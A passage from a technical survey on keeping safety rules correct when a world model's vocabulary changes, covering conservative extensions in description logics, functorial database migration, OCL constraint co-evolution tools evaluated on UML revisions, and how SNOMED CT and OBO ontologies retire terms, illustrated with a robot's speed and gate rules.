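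Ghilardi and colleagues settled the question for ALC, a standard description logic. Lutz then did the same with various co-authors for weaker and stronger languages: Lutz and Wolter (2007), in *Conservative Extensions in the Lightweight Description Logic EL*; Lutz, Walther and Wolter (2007), in *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics*; and Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Extensions in Horn Description Logics with Inverse Roles*. Their results for the proof-theoretic definition are:

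| Logic | What it can express | Worst-case time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EL | "and", "some" | exponential | Lutz and Wolter |
| ELI | EL plus reversed relations, such as "parent of" from "child of" | double exponential | Jung and colleagues |
| ALC | "and", "or", "not", "some", "all" | double exponential | Ghilardi and colleagues |
| ALCQI | ALC plus counting and reversed relations | double exponential | Lutz and colleagues |
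| ALCQIO | ALCQI plus names for individual things | undecidable | Lutz and colleagues |

Double exponential time can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n measures the size of the input. At n = 6 that is already about 18 billion billion. Conservativity is even harder to check under the model-theoretic definition. Lutz and colleagues show that it is undecidable even for ALC, which means that no program can give the right answer in every case. For full first-order logic, Kutz and Mossakowski note that it isn't even semi-decidable, so no program is guaranteed to eventually confirm every conservative extension.

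These are worst cases, and checking a revision is usually easier because engineers tend to add a few axioms to a large existing theory. For ALC, Ghilardi and colleagues give a method that takes time double exponential in the size of the addition but only single exponential in the size of the old ontology, which is no worse in kind than ordinary reasoning in ALC. If the addition introduces no new names, the check reduces to an ordinary test of whether one description can be satisfied. The gate axiom introduces no new names if the engineers add the two speeds and the definition first.

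In ALC, checking only the few words that appear in Rules A and B makes the worst case harder. Ghilardi and colleagues show that this restricted check still takes double exponential time in the worst case, even if the addition is a single fixed axiom. The shortest witness can also be triple exponential in length, which is too long for any reviewer to read.

It is more practical to write the new theory so that it rarely needs hard tests. Engineers can introduce new symbols by definition where possible, because anyone can recognise a definition by its form. They can list other new axioms separately, test them one at a time, and pass any that fail to somebody who can check the machinery. Botoeva and colleagues also describe fast algorithms for EL ontologies without circular definitions. Their broader notion of *inseparability*, which compares the consequences of two theories in a shared vocabulary,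 helps when the new version has deleted old axioms and so isn't an extension. This is usually the case when the curators of a large ontology publish a new version.

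## Moving data and constraints between database schemas

Engineers who revise a world model often have records written in its old variables. A controller might have logged the robot's speed and the state of its gate every second for years. After splitting the speed variable, the engineers will want to run Rule A on the new logs. They may also want to search the old logs for dangers that only the new variables can express. So they have to move both data and rules between vocabularies.

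Database engineers face the same task whenever they reorganise a database. *Functorial Data Migration* (Spivak, 2010) describes mathematically how a single map between the old and new layouts determines three ways of moving the data and identifies the rules that translate exactly.

### Tables, paths and functors

Spivak illustrates the idea with a small company database:

| Employee | Name | Manager | Department |
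|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Hilbert | 103 | q10 |
| 102 | Russell | 102 | x02 |
| 103 | Turing | 103 | q10 |

| Department | Name | Secretary |
|---|---|---|
| q10 | Sales | 101 |
| x02 | Production | 102 |

The first column of each table identifies the row, and every other column is a function. "Manager" maps each employee to an employee, and "Secretary" maps each department to an employee. A *schema* lists the tables and which table each column points to, but contains no rows. Names and other plain data count as one-column tables of permitted values.

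A *path* follows several columns in turn. From Hilbert, "Manager" leads to Turing, and "Department" then leads to q10. "Department" alone also leads from Hilbert to q10. The schema's designer can declare that these two paths always agree, so that everyone works in the same department as their manager. This declaration is called a *path equation*.

A schema's tables, columns and path equations form a *category*. A filled-in database assigns a set of rows to each table and a function to each column, and these functions satisfy every path equation. This assignment is a *functor* from the schema to sets.

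A schema change is also a functor, usually written F, but it goes from one schema to another. It maps each table to a table and each column to a path, and the translation of every path equation in the first schema must hold in the second. F is therefore much like a theory interpretation in which the path equations are the axioms.

### Merging two classes of seat

In an example from *Seven Sketches in Compositionality*, an airline keeps economy seats and first-class seats in separate tables, each with columns for position and price. A new schema has a single table of airline seats with the same two columns, and F sends both old tables to it. Suppose the old tables contain these rows, with seat 5C entered in both by mistake:

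| Old table | Position | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 12A | $200 |
| Economy | 5C | $300 |
| First class | 5C | $300 |
| First class | 1A | $900 |

F gives rise to three *migrations*:

- *Delta* (Δ) runs backwards, from new data to old. It fills each old table with a copy of the new table that F sends it to, so every airline seat ends up in both economy and first class.
- *Sigma* (Σ) runs forwards and puts the old rows together. The new table gets four rows, two of them for 5C.
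- *Pi* (Π) runs forwards and makes one row for each pair of an economy seat and a first-class seat with the same position and price. The new table gets one row, for 5C.

In a correct database Pi would return nothing here, because no seat belongs to both classes. Pi would be useful if, for example, one old table listed first-class seats and the other listed seats in a rewards programme. It would then return the first-class seats in the programme.

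When the old tables have different columns, Sigma fills the gaps with placeholders. Spivak merges a table of three people's social security numbers with a table of four people's salaries. Sigma returns seven rows, with a placeholder such as "T1-001.Salary" in each gap, and someone can fill in the missing values later. Pi returns complete rows, but only for the two people who appear in both tables.

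Sigma and Pi are the two *adjoints* of Delta, just as "some" and "all" are the adjoints of substitution for plain sets. A map between two databases on the same schema sends each row of the first to a row of the second with matching columns. Let I be the old data and J any table of airline seats.

- To map Σ(I) into J, we choose a matching seat in J for every economy row and every first-class row. That is the same as mapping I into Δ(J), because both tables of Δ(J) are copies of J.
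- To map J into Π(I), we choose a matching pair for every seat in J. That is the same as choosing an economy row and a first-class row for each seat, which maps Δ(J) into I.

These two correspondences determine Sigma and Pi, except for how the rows are numbered. Once someone has supplied F, the engineers only have to choose which migration to use.

### What a round trip loses or invents

If the airline converts its data and then converts them back, the result depends on the migrations it chose:

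| Starting data | Migrations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The four old rows | Sigma, then Delta | All four rows in economy and all four in first class |
| The four old rows | Pi, then Delta | Only 5C, once in each class |
| New table with 12A, 5C and 1A | Delta, then Sigma | Six rows, with each seat listed twice |
| New table with 12A, 5C and 1A | Delta, then Pi | The original three seats |

The last round trip succeeds only because no two seats have the same position and price. If two aircraft each had a seat 12A at $200, Pi would pair each seat with itself and with the other, and the round trip would return four rows instead of two.

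Spivak notes that round trips work for all data only if F is an *equivalence*, roughly meaning that the two schemas can store the same information. He turns the merger of the two tables of people into an equivalence by giving each old table a column that points to the same person's row in the other. The airline can't do this, because its old tables list different seats. It could keep each seat's class as a column of the new table, but because Delta only copies data, the airline would then need a query to rebuild the old tables.

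Data can come back from a successful round trip with different values. Schultz and Wisnesky (2015), in *Algebraic Data Integration*, point out that the original model ignores what the data values are called. A table of people called Alice, Bob and Sue counts as the same as one that calls them Amy, Bill and Susan. By this standard, a robot log would count as unchanged even if "stopped" and "fast" were swapped throughout. Schultz and Wisnesky therefore hold data values fixed and let only row identifiers vary.

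### Old and new logs of the robot's speed

Suppose each row of the robot's old log is a reading with a column for speed, and the new log has columns for base speed and arm speed. In Spivak's basic model, F can only send "speed" to a path that exists in the new schema, so it must choose either base speed or arm speed. *Algebraic Databases* (Schultz, Spivak and colleagues, 2016) adds operations on data, so that anything with a length and a width also has an area. With an operation for taking the maximum, F can send "speed" to the higher of base speed and arm speed. Delta then converts any new log into the old format by calculating a single speed for each reading.

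The other direction is harder, because the old log doesn't contain the two new speeds. Take an old log of three readings in which the robot was stopped, slow and fast:

- Sigma returns three readings with placeholders for both speeds. It keeps what the old log did establish, such as that the faster of the two speeds in the last reading was "fast".
- Pi returns a row for every pair of speeds that fits the old reading, which makes nine rows in all.

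An investigator asks which readings had a fast arm. Schultz and Wisnesky's software returns a row only if it can prove that the row meets the condition. It can't prove this for any of Sigma's three rows, so it returns none. This means only that the log doesn't prove the arm was ever fast. From Pi's nine rows it returns three, all from the old fast reading. An investigator who wants every reading in which the arm might have been fast needs Pi.

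Pi is often impractical for this purpose. If speed were a number instead of one of three categories, a single old reading could have infinitely many counterparts. For this reason, Schultz and Wisnesky usually forbid queries that range over all possible data values.

### Constraints that always hold, and what that costs

All three migrations return a valid database on the destination schema, so the result always satisfies that schema's path equations and has a value in every column of every row. These guarantees are weaker than they sound, because Sigma can meet both by inventing or merging data.

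Nobody measured the arm's speed for the old log, so Sigma's version of the log contains a placeholder arm speed for every reading. A rule that every reading has an arm speed therefore holds, but a safety case that cites the rule as evidence of monitoring would be wrong.

Merging can be what the engineers want. In one of Schultz and Wisnesky's examples, the new schema requires each amphibian to count as only one animal, and Sigma merges rows to enforce this. But suppose the old log records the gate twice, from a camera and from a latch switch, and the new schema declares that the two columns always agree. If one old reading has the camera at "open" and the latch at "shut", Sigma satisfies the new schema by making "open" equal to "shut". Rule B then can't distinguish open gates from shut ones, because every gate is both. Pi leaves out the reading on which the sensors disagree, which may be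 the one an investigator most needs.

Sigma's error is a failure of conservativity, because the migrated data make "open equals shut" provable when it wasn't before. Schultz and Wisnesky state that Delta and Pi preserve conservativity but Sigma doesn't, and that no program can decide in every case whether conservativity holds. Their simple test replaces placeholders with known values wherever possible and accepts the data if every remaining equation is trivial or already provable. The test would catch "open equals shut", but it also rejects some harmless data, such as two unknown numbers with the constraint that adding 1 to either gives the same result.

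### Keys and other if–then constraints

Many useful constraints aren't path equations. One example is a *key*, a column or group of columns that identifies a row. Position is a key for seats if no two seats have the same position. Another common constraint requires every row of one table to have at least one row of another table pointing to it, as in "every gate has a sensor". Schultz and Wisnesky warn that Pi may no longer exist if designers build constraints like these into the schema. Designers can avoid this by keeping the constraints outside the schema and testing them separately.

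*Seven Sketches in Compositionality* mentions that such constraints correspond to what mathematicians call *lifting problems*, which Spivak studied in later work. Each constraint consists of an "if" pattern P, a "then" pattern Q, and a map from P to Q. A database satisfies the constraint if every occurrence of P in it extends to an occurrence of Q:

| Constraint | "If" pattern P | "Then" pattern Q |
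|---|---|---|
| Position is a key | Two seats with the same position | A single seat |
| Every gate has a sensor | A gate | A gate with a sensor pointing to it |
| Rule B | A reading with the gate open | The same reading with speed stopped |

A pattern is itself a small database, so engineers can migrate it like any other. Finding P in Δ(J) is the same as finding Σ(P) in J, by the correspondence for Sigma. Finding P in Π(I) is the same as finding Δ(P) in I, by the correspondence for Pi. Two exact rules follow:

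- Delta's output satisfies the constraint from P to Q exactly when the original data satisfy the constraint from Σ(P) to Σ(Q).
- Pi's output satisfies the constraint from P to Q exactly when the original data satisfy the constraint from Δ(P) to Δ(Q).

Engineers can therefore check these constraints before running Delta or Pi. The adjunction gives no such rule for Sigma because it describes maps out of Σ(I), and finding a pattern in Σ(I) requires a map into it. In general, engineers have to run Sigma and check the result.

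Constraints that Sigma breaks are easy to find. Position is a key in each of the airline's old tables, but the merged table lists 5C twice. Similarly, suppose a factory merges its table of gates and its table of doors into a table of entrances. If every gate has a sensor but one door has none, "every entrance has a sensor" is false after the merge.

### Rewriting rules and queries

When speed is split into base speed and arm speed, migrating Rule B's two patterns with Sigma amounts to substitution, so "speed is stopped" becomes "the faster of base speed and arm speed is stopped". The translation is exact, as Goguen and Burstall's satisfaction condition requires of any institution, and Schultz and Wisnesky note that their system is one.

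As before, an exact translation can still be a bad one. Suppose the airline had a rule that every economy seat costs less than $500. Because F sends the economy table to the table of all seats, the translated rule is that every airline seat costs less than $500, which seat 1A violates. The translation is exact with respect to Delta, but it is bad because Delta treats every airline seat as an economy seat.

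Substitution also works for queries. A query that lists violations of Rule B in old logs becomes one that lists violations of the translated rule in new logs. For conversions that also filter or combine rows, Schultz and Wisnesky provide a query language in which users specify which rows to take, what conditions the rows must meet and what to return. The airline could use it to rebuild its economy table from the seats whose class is "economy".

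Before running a query, the software has to check that the results will obey the target schema's path equations. It translates each equation into one that it must prove from the source schema. In one example, a query makes every employee their own manager, and the target schema requires managers to work in the same department as their staff, so the software only has to prove that each employee's department equals itself. If every proof succeeds, the results will obey the path equations for any data, so nobody has to check them each time the query runs.

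The proofs can be difficult. A program that works through the consequences of some equations will eventually confirm that two expressions are equal, but it may run forever if they aren't. Schultz and Wisnesky's tool, AQL, tries to turn the equations into simplification rules, so that two expressions are equal exactly when they simplify to the same thing. This often works, but not always. Schultz and Wisnesky say they built AQL only to show that this kind of data integration is possible. Schultz and colleagues report that people have used a related tool, OPL, on various real-world examples.

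### When the functor points the wrong way

A rule translates exactly from the schema where a functor starts to the schema where it ends. When the engineers split speed, the functor starts at the old schema, as they need. When they merge the gate and door columns into "access", the functor starts at the new schema, because "access is open" means "gate or door is open" in the old variables. A new rule about access therefore translates exactly into the old schema, but Rule B has to be translated from old to new, against the functor's direction, so the engineers must again choose between a strict translation and a lenient one.

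The redrawn "near" has no suitable functor in either direction, because neither version determines the other. The software will still accept an unsuitable functor that sends the old "near" column to the new one, because it satisfies the definition. A person has to supply F and check that it preserves the meaning of each column, since the mathematics does neither.

Path equations can expose some of these mistakes, and Spivak lists this among their advantages. In his example, a landline's area code matches the region where the phone is, but a mobile phone's area code may not. Suppose a company's old schema covers only landlines and declares this match as a path equation, while its new schema uses "phone" for mobiles too and drops the equation. The map that sends "phone" to "phone" doesn't preserve the equation, so it isn't a functor from the old schema to the new one, and the software will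 reject it.

Engineers could protect "near" in the same way. If the old schema has a column for a person's distance from the base, they can add an equation stating that near is "yes" exactly when that distance is at most 2 m. The equation is no longer true after the redrawing, so they should leave it out of the new schema. The software will then reject the map from "near" to "near". As with a theory interpretation, the map will pass if they copy the old equation into the new schema by mistake.

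Instead of looking for a direct functor, the engineers can relate the old and new schemas through a third one. There are two ways to arrange this:

- In a *cospan*, both schemas have a functor into the third. For "near", the third schema could record the two distances that the old and new definitions use, so that both translate exactly.
- In a *span*, the third schema has a functor into each of the other two. It could contain only speed, gate and door, which haven't changed. Rule B carries over exactly, but nobody can state Rule A in this schema because it has no column for near.

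Schultz and Wisnesky's queries already work through cospans, although users don't have to see them. Each query corresponds to moving data into a third schema with Pi and then out again with Delta. An earlier query language by Spivak and Wisnesky required users to write three schema mappings for every query, which the developers found hard to program with.

With the cospan, engineers can state old Rule A precisely and compare it with a rule based on the new "near". They still can't express old Rule A in the new schema alone, because the second functor points the wrong way. They also can't use the cospan to work out what the new "near" would have been in an old log that recorded only "yes" or "no". Sigma would fill the column with placeholders, and Pi would have to range over every possible distance. To convert the log properly, they would need the original distance measurements.

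## Choosing among several valid rewrites of a constraint

Database tools can translate a constraint if given a map between the two schemas. Software modellers often have just two versions of a model, with no map between them, and a set of constraints that fit only the older version. A constraint may have several valid rewrites, which can differ in what they permit.

### Metamodels and their constraints

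A *metamodel* defines a modelling language by listing the kinds of element that a model can contain and the properties of each kind. The Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for designing software, has a metamodel with elements such as classes and interfaces. Such a list can't express every rule, so designers add constraints in the *Object Constraint Language* (OCL). One of UML's constraints forbids circular inheritance, in which an element is its own ancestor.

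An OCL constraint has a *context*, which is the kind of element it applies to, and a body, which can follow properties from one element to the next. Rules A and B could be OCL constraints whose context is the robot's cell.

When a metamodel changes, its constraints may have to change too, which researchers call *co-evolution*. Khelladi, Hebig and colleagues (2016), in *Metamodel and Constraints Co-evolution*, report that version 2.4.1 of UML had more than 750 OCL constraints, and that people had adapted them by hand as the metamodel changed. They built a tool that does part of the work in four steps:

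1. It detects how the metamodel changed. It records each edit and groups related edits, so that deleting a property from one class and adding it to a linked class counts as a move. The user confirms the list.
2. It finds every place where a constraint uses a changed element.
3. It proposes one or more rewrites for each of these places.
4. It applies the rewrite that the user picks. The user can also ignore the proposals and edit the constraint by hand.

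### When one value becomes several

The tool's designers wanted it to offer a choice because sometimes a property that had one value can now have many. A constraint on the old value could then apply to every value or to at least one. OCL has an operator for each, `forAll` and `exists`, and both produce a valid constraint.

If the engineers keep the property "speed" but let it hold two values, one for the base and one for the arm, Rule A's requirement near a person, `speed <> fast` (OCL for "speed is not fast"), no longer makes sense, because it compares a collection of speeds with a single speed. The engineers can rewrite it with `forAll`, so that neither part may be fast, or with `exists`, so that it is enough for one part not to be fast. Using `forAll` is equivalent to taking "speed" to mean the faster of the two speeds, and using `exists` to taking it to mean the slower. If the old "speed"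 might have been either of the new ones, `forAll` gives the strict translation and `exists` the lenient one.

The label on the menu doesn't settle which is which. An engineer could have written the same requirement as `not (speed = fast)`. If the tool then puts only the comparison inside the new operator and leaves the "not" outside, the results swap:

| Old wording | Rewritten with `forAll` | Pairs permitted (of 9) | Rewritten with `exists` | Pairs permitted (of 9) |
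|---|---|---|---|---|
| `speed <> fast` | No speed is fast | 4 | Some speed isn't fast | 8 |
| `not (speed = fast)` | Not every speed is fast | 8 | Some speed being fast is forbidden | 4 |

Khelladi and colleagues describe the `forAll` rewrite as requiring the constraint to hold for every value, which is true of the first row but not the second. A user who always picks `forAll` because it sounds more cautious could therefore let the arm swing fast beside a person. Users need to read the whole rewritten rule before accepting it.

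### Three factors that narrow the choice

The tool doesn't always offer every rewrite. Khelladi and colleagues identify three factors that determine which ones make sense: the change to the metamodel, where the constraint uses the changed element, and the constraint's context.

In their example, a metamodel has a class called Component with a subclass called Composite. Somebody moves the property "depth" down from Component to Composite, so components that aren't composites no longer have a depth. The right repair differs between three constraints that all use depth:

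- A constraint on another class reaches depth through a link to a component. It needs an "if" that first checks whether the component is a composite.
- A constraint on the depth of components now has to apply to composites instead, so the tool copies it to Composite and removes the original.
- A constraint that already applies to composites needs no repair, because composites still have a depth.

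The tool has 17 rewrites for eight kinds of change:

| Change to the metamodel | Rewrites available |
|---|---|
| Rename an element | 1 |
| Delete an element | 1 |
| Let a property have many values instead of one | 5 |
| Move a property to a linked class | 3 |
| Push a property down to subclasses | 3 |
| Extract some properties into a new class | 2 |
| Fold a class into one it is linked to | 3 |
| Flatten a hierarchy by removing a superclass | 1 |

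(The column adds up to 19 because moving a property and extracting a class share two rewrites.) Applying all three factors usually leaves only one or two candidates. But for the change from one value to many, all five remain, and only the user can decide among them.

The list doesn't include splitting one property into two. If the engineers replaced "speed" with "base speed" and "arm speed", the tool would record one deletion and two additions. The only rewrite it offers for a deletion is to delete the constraint, so it would presumably propose dropping Rules A and B. The user could ignore the proposal, but would then have to write the new rules without help.

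### From UML 1.5 to UML 2.0

Khelladi and colleagues tested the tool on a real revision, the change from version 1.5 to version 2.0 of the part of UML that describes class diagrams. The old version had 73 constraints, and the revision affected 54 of them. The researchers compared the tool's results with what UML's authors had done by hand:

| Tool | UML's authors | Constraints | Counted as correct |
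|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Deleted | 28 | yes |
| Rewrote | Kept, with the same text | 11 | yes |
| Rewrote | Kept, with different text but the same meaning | 4 | yes |
| Rewrote | Kept, with a different meaning | 4 | no |
| Rewrote | Deleted | 7 | no |

The tool was therefore correct for 43 of the 54 constraints, or 80%. If only identical text counts, the figure is 39, or 72%.

Deletions account for 28 of the 43 successes, and they were easy because those constraints used classes or properties that no longer existed. The official version of UML deleted 35 affected constraints in all, so a program that deleted every affected constraint would have scored 65%. Of the 26 constraints that the tool rewrote, 15 (58%) had the same meaning as the official version.

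The researchers also acted as the user, choosing the rewrites closest to the official version and never using the option to ignore the proposals. The 80% therefore measures how often someone who already knew the right answer could find it among the proposals. Engineers revising a safety specification have no official version to consult, and the study provides no evidence about how often they would choose correctly.

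The study also provides little evidence about the choice between `forAll` and `exists`. Khelladi and colleagues mention using `forAll` on the UML constraints but don't mention using `exists`. They report needing alternatives for properties pushed down to subclasses and for classes folded into others. For the pushed-down properties, the tool's three factors seem to largely determine the choice. The study supports offering alternatives, but it doesn't show how often the hardest choice comes up in practice.

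*SAC-OCL* (Khelladi, Bendraou and Gervais, 2016) adds five more case studies and reports 83% for one, a metamodel for software metrics, and 100% for the other four. The researchers again acted as the user. *A semi-automatic maintenance and co-evolution of OCL constraints with (meta)model evolution* (Khelladi, Bendraou and colleagues, 2017) reports averages over six case studies of 92% for matching text and 93% for matching meaning. These averages appear to weight each case equally, regardless of how many constraints it had. The four perfect scores raise them well above the UML result. The UML case is the only one of the six with a breakdown of deletions and rewrites, which is in the first study.

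### Constraints that people changed or dropped on purpose

The mismatches are more informative than the score. In four cases the tool produced a valid rewrite, but UML's designers had given the constraint a different meaning. One example is the ban on circular inheritance. It originally applied to a class called GeneralizableElement, which became PackageableElement in the new version. The tool changed only the class name, but UML's designers applied the constraint to Classifier, a subclass of PackageableElement, so that it covered fewer elements.

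The tool's version is arguably more faithful to the old constraint than the one UML's authors wrote. The study counts it as wrong because it differs from theirs. But they were revising the language as well as repairing it, and no tool could have learned from the metamodel alone that they wanted a narrower rule. For a safety specification, it would be better for the engineers to accept a faithful translation first and then narrow it as a separate change, with a reason that a reviewer can examine.

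UML 2 also dropped 12 of the 19 constraints that the revision hadn't affected. These were still valid in the new version, so a tool that looks for broken constraints would not have flagged them. One of them allowed an interface to contain only operations. UML 2 lets an interface have attributes as well, which would explain why that constraint was dropped. If so, the revision changed what counts as an interface.

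The reasons for the other deletions are harder to guess. The tool rewrote seven constraints that UML's authors had deleted, and six of them needed only a name change. Khelladi and colleagues found this surprising. They suggest that the constraints may have become meaningless, or that people lost them because they had no tool to help. Comparing the two versions shows that the constraints disappeared, but not whether anybody meant to remove them. If a safety rule disappeared in this way, a later engineer would have the same trouble telling whether the hazard had gone or somebody had made a mistake.

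### One fixed rewrite for each change

Earlier tools avoided the choice by attaching a single rewrite to each kind of change. Marković and Baar (2007), in *Refactoring OCL annotated UML class diagrams*, do this for refactorings, changes that improve a model's structure without changing what it means. They aim to keep the constraints syntactically valid, and they formally prove that one of their rules does so. *A Graphical Approach to Prove the Semantic Preservation of UML/OCL Refactoring Rules* gives a criterion for whether a rule also preserves meaning and a technique for proving that it does, illustrated with the rule for moving an attribute.

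A fixed rewrite makes sense for a true refactoring, because the old meaning is still available and the user has no reason to want a different one. But even simple changes can involve a hidden choice. In one of Marković and Baar's small examples, a model contains items and views, and every view's name must include the name of its item. Renaming an item breaks this rule. They list three remedies: forbid the renaming, delete the views, or rename the views too. They develop the third, which is probably what most users would want, but a tool that applied it automatically would not offer users the other two.

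Hassam, Sadou and colleagues (2011), in *Assistance System for OCL Constraints Adaptation during Metamodel Evolution*, involve the designer more. Their tool highlights the constraints that should be removed and suggests how to adapt the others. Its rules are also designed to preserve syntactic correctness.

*Systematic Co-Evolution of OCL Expressions* (Kusel, Etzlstorfer and colleagues, 2015) leaves the old expressions almost unchanged. It adds small functions that calculate each old property from the new model, so expressions can use the new model as if it were the old one. For instance, if somebody renames "id" to "name", a function called "id" returns the name. This is close to what Delta does for databases, and it makes the correspondence visible because each function defines an old property in terms of the new model.

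When a property goes from one value to many, their function returns an arbitrary one of the values. The result is correct as long as the collection has only one member, as it may just after somebody converts the old data. For the robot with two speeds, Rule A would check the speed of either the base or the arm, and the rewrite doesn't specify which. The rule would compile, and it might pass its tests while the arm stayed folded.

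A compiler can't detect such errors, so Kusel and colleagues check meaning against separate requirements. In their example, a program turns classes into database tables, and one requirement is that each table's name contains the name of the package the class came from. But the requirements are also written in the metamodel's vocabulary, so somebody has to translate them too. When the metamodel loses its property for packages, the package name in the requirement becomes a wildcard that matches any text. The check is then weaker exactly where the metamodel has lost information, unless the user decides what should replace the missing name.

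### Searching for rewrites

Batot, Kessentini and colleagues explain in *Heuristic-based Recommendation for Metamodel–OCL Coevolution* (2017) that deleting a class from the metamodel can make a model that the constraints accepted identical to one they rejected. Merging the gate and door did something similar to two states of the robot's cell. Whether the new constraints should accept the resulting model depends on what the developer wants, so a tool has to ask somebody.

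The tool makes random edits to the old constraints, such as changing a name or a context, rather than applying a fixed rewrite for each change. It keeps the sets of constraints that have few edits, few syntax errors and little lost information. It often ends up with more than 50 sets, so it picks out a few to show the user.

One of the edits, called pruning, replaces part of a constraint with "true" or "false". Removing a condition this way can make the constraint much stricter. The paper gives the example of a constraint on state machines, which are diagrams of a system's states and the transitions between them. The constraint says that two transitions from the same state can't have the same trigger. If the tool prunes the part about triggers, the constraint still parses, but it now forbids two transitions from the same state altogether. The search discourages pruning by counting it as two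 edits instead of one.

Batot and colleagues ran the tool 30 times on each of three cases and counted a constraint as found if its exact expected text appeared anywhere in the final collection:

- In a model of families, it found all four affected constraints in 25 runs.
- In a model of state machines, it found all five in 17 runs.
- In a model of project management, which came from Hassam, Sadou and Fleurquin, in *Adapting OCL Constraints After a Refactoring of their Model*, it found four of the six in every run and never found the other two.

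Random search did much worse, averaging between one and just over two constraints per run. The project-management case is the most relevant to a revised world model because it splits one class into three. The tool missed two constraints in that case, both of which needed complex changes that its edits couldn't produce.

The state-machine case also shows that two constraints can have nearly identical text but different meanings. One generated constraint used "events" where the expected one used "event", and both names existed in the new metamodel but referred to different things. Batot and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't fully separate correct constraints from partly correct ones. They propose testing candidates on example models for which people already know the old verdict.

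### A broken constraint and some missing ones

*Identifying Metamodel Inaccurate Structures During Metamodel/Constraint Co-Evolution* (Cherfa, Mesli-Kesraoui and colleagues, 2021) tests another tool that uses no language model, on UML state machines over the same revision, from 1.5 to 2.0. The tool adapted 15 of the 25 usable constraints, and the paper reports perfect precision and recall.

Those scores measure whether the tool and UML's authors changed the same constraints, which is easier than changing them in the same way. In some cases the tool deleted a constraint that UML's authors had rewritten. One such constraint concerned transitions into a join, where parallel paths meet. It mentioned a link that no longer existed, so the tool deleted the whole constraint. UML's authors cut the part about the link and kept the requirement that such a transition start from a state.

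The people who wrote UML made mistakes too. Another constraint used a property called "top", which version 2.0 had removed. The tool deleted that constraint at once, but it stayed in the standard until version 2.5. According to Cherfa and colleagues, the correction took ten years. A verifier stops when a symbol is missing, but somebody has to run it for that to help.

Changing the vocabulary can require new constraints as well as rewrites of old ones. In UML 1.5, only one special kind of state could refer to a separate state machine. UML 2.0 moved that property up to states in general, so final states, which mark the end of a process, inherited it. Version 2.0 therefore needed a new constraint saying that a final state has no such machine. Version 1.5 didn't need one because its vocabulary had no way to give a final state a separate machine.

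Cherfa and colleagues' tool warns users about changes that often create such gaps. It anticipated 11 of the 23 constraints added to UML for state machines, but most of its 103 warnings matched no new constraint. The gap was larger for class diagrams. Khelladi and colleagues classified 84 of the 110 constraints in version 2.0 as new, so even a tool that reproduced every surviving constraint would have supplied less than a quarter of the 110.

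## Following a category through ontology versions and mappings

When a constraint disappeared between two versions of UML, a reader comparing them couldn't tell whether anyone had meant to drop it. Hospitals need to avoid this uncertainty because they must still be able to interpret a patient's old records after the vocabulary changes. People who maintain biomedical vocabularies therefore record what happened to each category they retire, and often whether a program may substitute another.

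Many of these vocabularies are *ontologies*. In computing, an ontology is a description of the categories in a subject and the relations between them, written formally so that a program can reason with it. The categories are called *classes*, and one class is a *subclass* of another if all its members also belong to the other. Ontologies can be very large, such as SNOMED CT, a terminology for health records that had more than 300,000 entries in January 2009, according to Jiménez-Ruiz, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2011), in *Logic-based assessment of the compatibility of UMLS ontology sources*.

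### Retiring a term instead of redefining it

OWL, the standard language for ontologies on the web, lets curators give each release its own version identifier. A user can learn from the identifier which release a rule was written for, but not what has happened to a particular class since then.

The Gene Ontology, which describes what gene products do, and related ontologies follow shared rules. One rule, the OBO Foundry's *Stability of Term Meaning*, requires a term to keep referring to the same things. If a new definition would substantially change what the term refers to, curators have to create a new term with a new identifier. Discovering more members doesn't count as a change, so the term "phosphoprotein" would stay as it is if a study found 2,000 more proteins that fit its definition.

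Under this rule, the engineers couldn't have moved the boundary of "near" and kept its name. They would have had to create a new variable, perhaps "near moving part", and retire the old one. Rule A would then have failed to parse, so somebody would have had to look at it. But this works only if people create a new variable whenever the meaning changes. The OBO Foundry automatically checks whether each retired term has the right label and no remaining logical axioms, but it leaves curators to judge whether an edited definition still refers to the same things.

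A retired term keeps its identifier and usually its written definition, and curators should point users to a successor. They use "replaced by" for an exact replacement and "consider" for an inexact one. According to obophenotype's *Keep terms up-to-date*, a program can safely move old data to a "replaced by" term, but a person has to choose when the successor is marked "consider".

The documentation for INCATools, a set of ontology software, includes the example of a retired Gene Ontology term, "ribosomal chaperone activity". Curators withdrew it because it described a class of gene products and a biological process rather than a molecular function. The term's entry gives this reason and lists three other terms. A program that found the old term in a database would have no basis for choosing among the three, but a biologist could use them as a starting point.

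Splits need some warning too. Mondo's *SOP splitting terms*, a procedure for a disease ontology, has curators notify users and wait two release cycles for objections before creating the new terms and retiring the old one.

### What a query receives after a split

SNOMED CT has a finer set of links, called *historical associations*, from inactive concepts to active ones. When editors inactivate a concept, they record a reason, such as "duplicate" or "ambiguous", and then choose an association. SNOMED International's *Draft Editorial Guidance* explains what each one means for old records:

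| Association | When editors use it | What should happen to an old record |
|---|---|---|
| SAME AS | The old concept duplicated the new one | A program can switch to the new concept without review |
| REPLACED BY | The new concept is similar but not equivalent | The user can accept it or choose a better one |
| POSSIBLY EQUIVALENT TO | The old concept was ambiguous, and each new one is a possible meaning | The user picks one |
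| PARTIALLY EQUIVALENT TO | The old concept joined several things with "and" or "with" | The record needs all the new concepts |
| POSSIBLY REPLACED BY | Research has divided an outdated concept, and no new one matches it exactly | The user picks one or supplies another |

SAME AS is the only association for which the guidance says users don't need to review the replacement. Replacement under PARTIALLY EQUIVALENT TO could probably be automated too, because the new concepts together mean what the old one meant and users don't have to choose between them.

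Automatically substituting the target of a REPLACED BY association can change the meaning considerably, even though there is only one target. Among the sample entries in SNOMED International's *Historical Association Reference Sets*, "Special care of patient with contagious disease" becomes "Care of patient with infectious disease", although not every infectious disease is contagious. Another entry replaces "Evans and Lloyd-Thomas syndrome" with "Normal variation in position". If a program made that substitution, a rule that applied to patients with any syndrome would stop applying to patients with this one.

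Most queries return only active concepts, so old records can drop out of the results without an error message. In an example from SNOMED International's *History Supplements*, a count of all referrals misses 738,090 patient records that use an inactive concept for referral to radiology. Users can avoid this by adding one of three settings to the query. HISTORY-MIN adds inactive concepts with an exact equivalent, HISTORY-MOD also uses some looser associations, and HISTORY-MAX uses all of them.

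The same page has an example of a split. "Unilateral mastalgia", meaning pain in one breast, is inactive and linked by POSSIBLY EQUIVALENT TO to two active concepts, one for the left breast and one for the right. A clinician looking for patients with breast pain finds the old records only with HISTORY-MAX. The result would be less welcome if she wanted patients with pain in the left breast:

| Query | HISTORY-MIN or HISTORY-MOD | HISTORY-MAX | Do all the old records qualify? |
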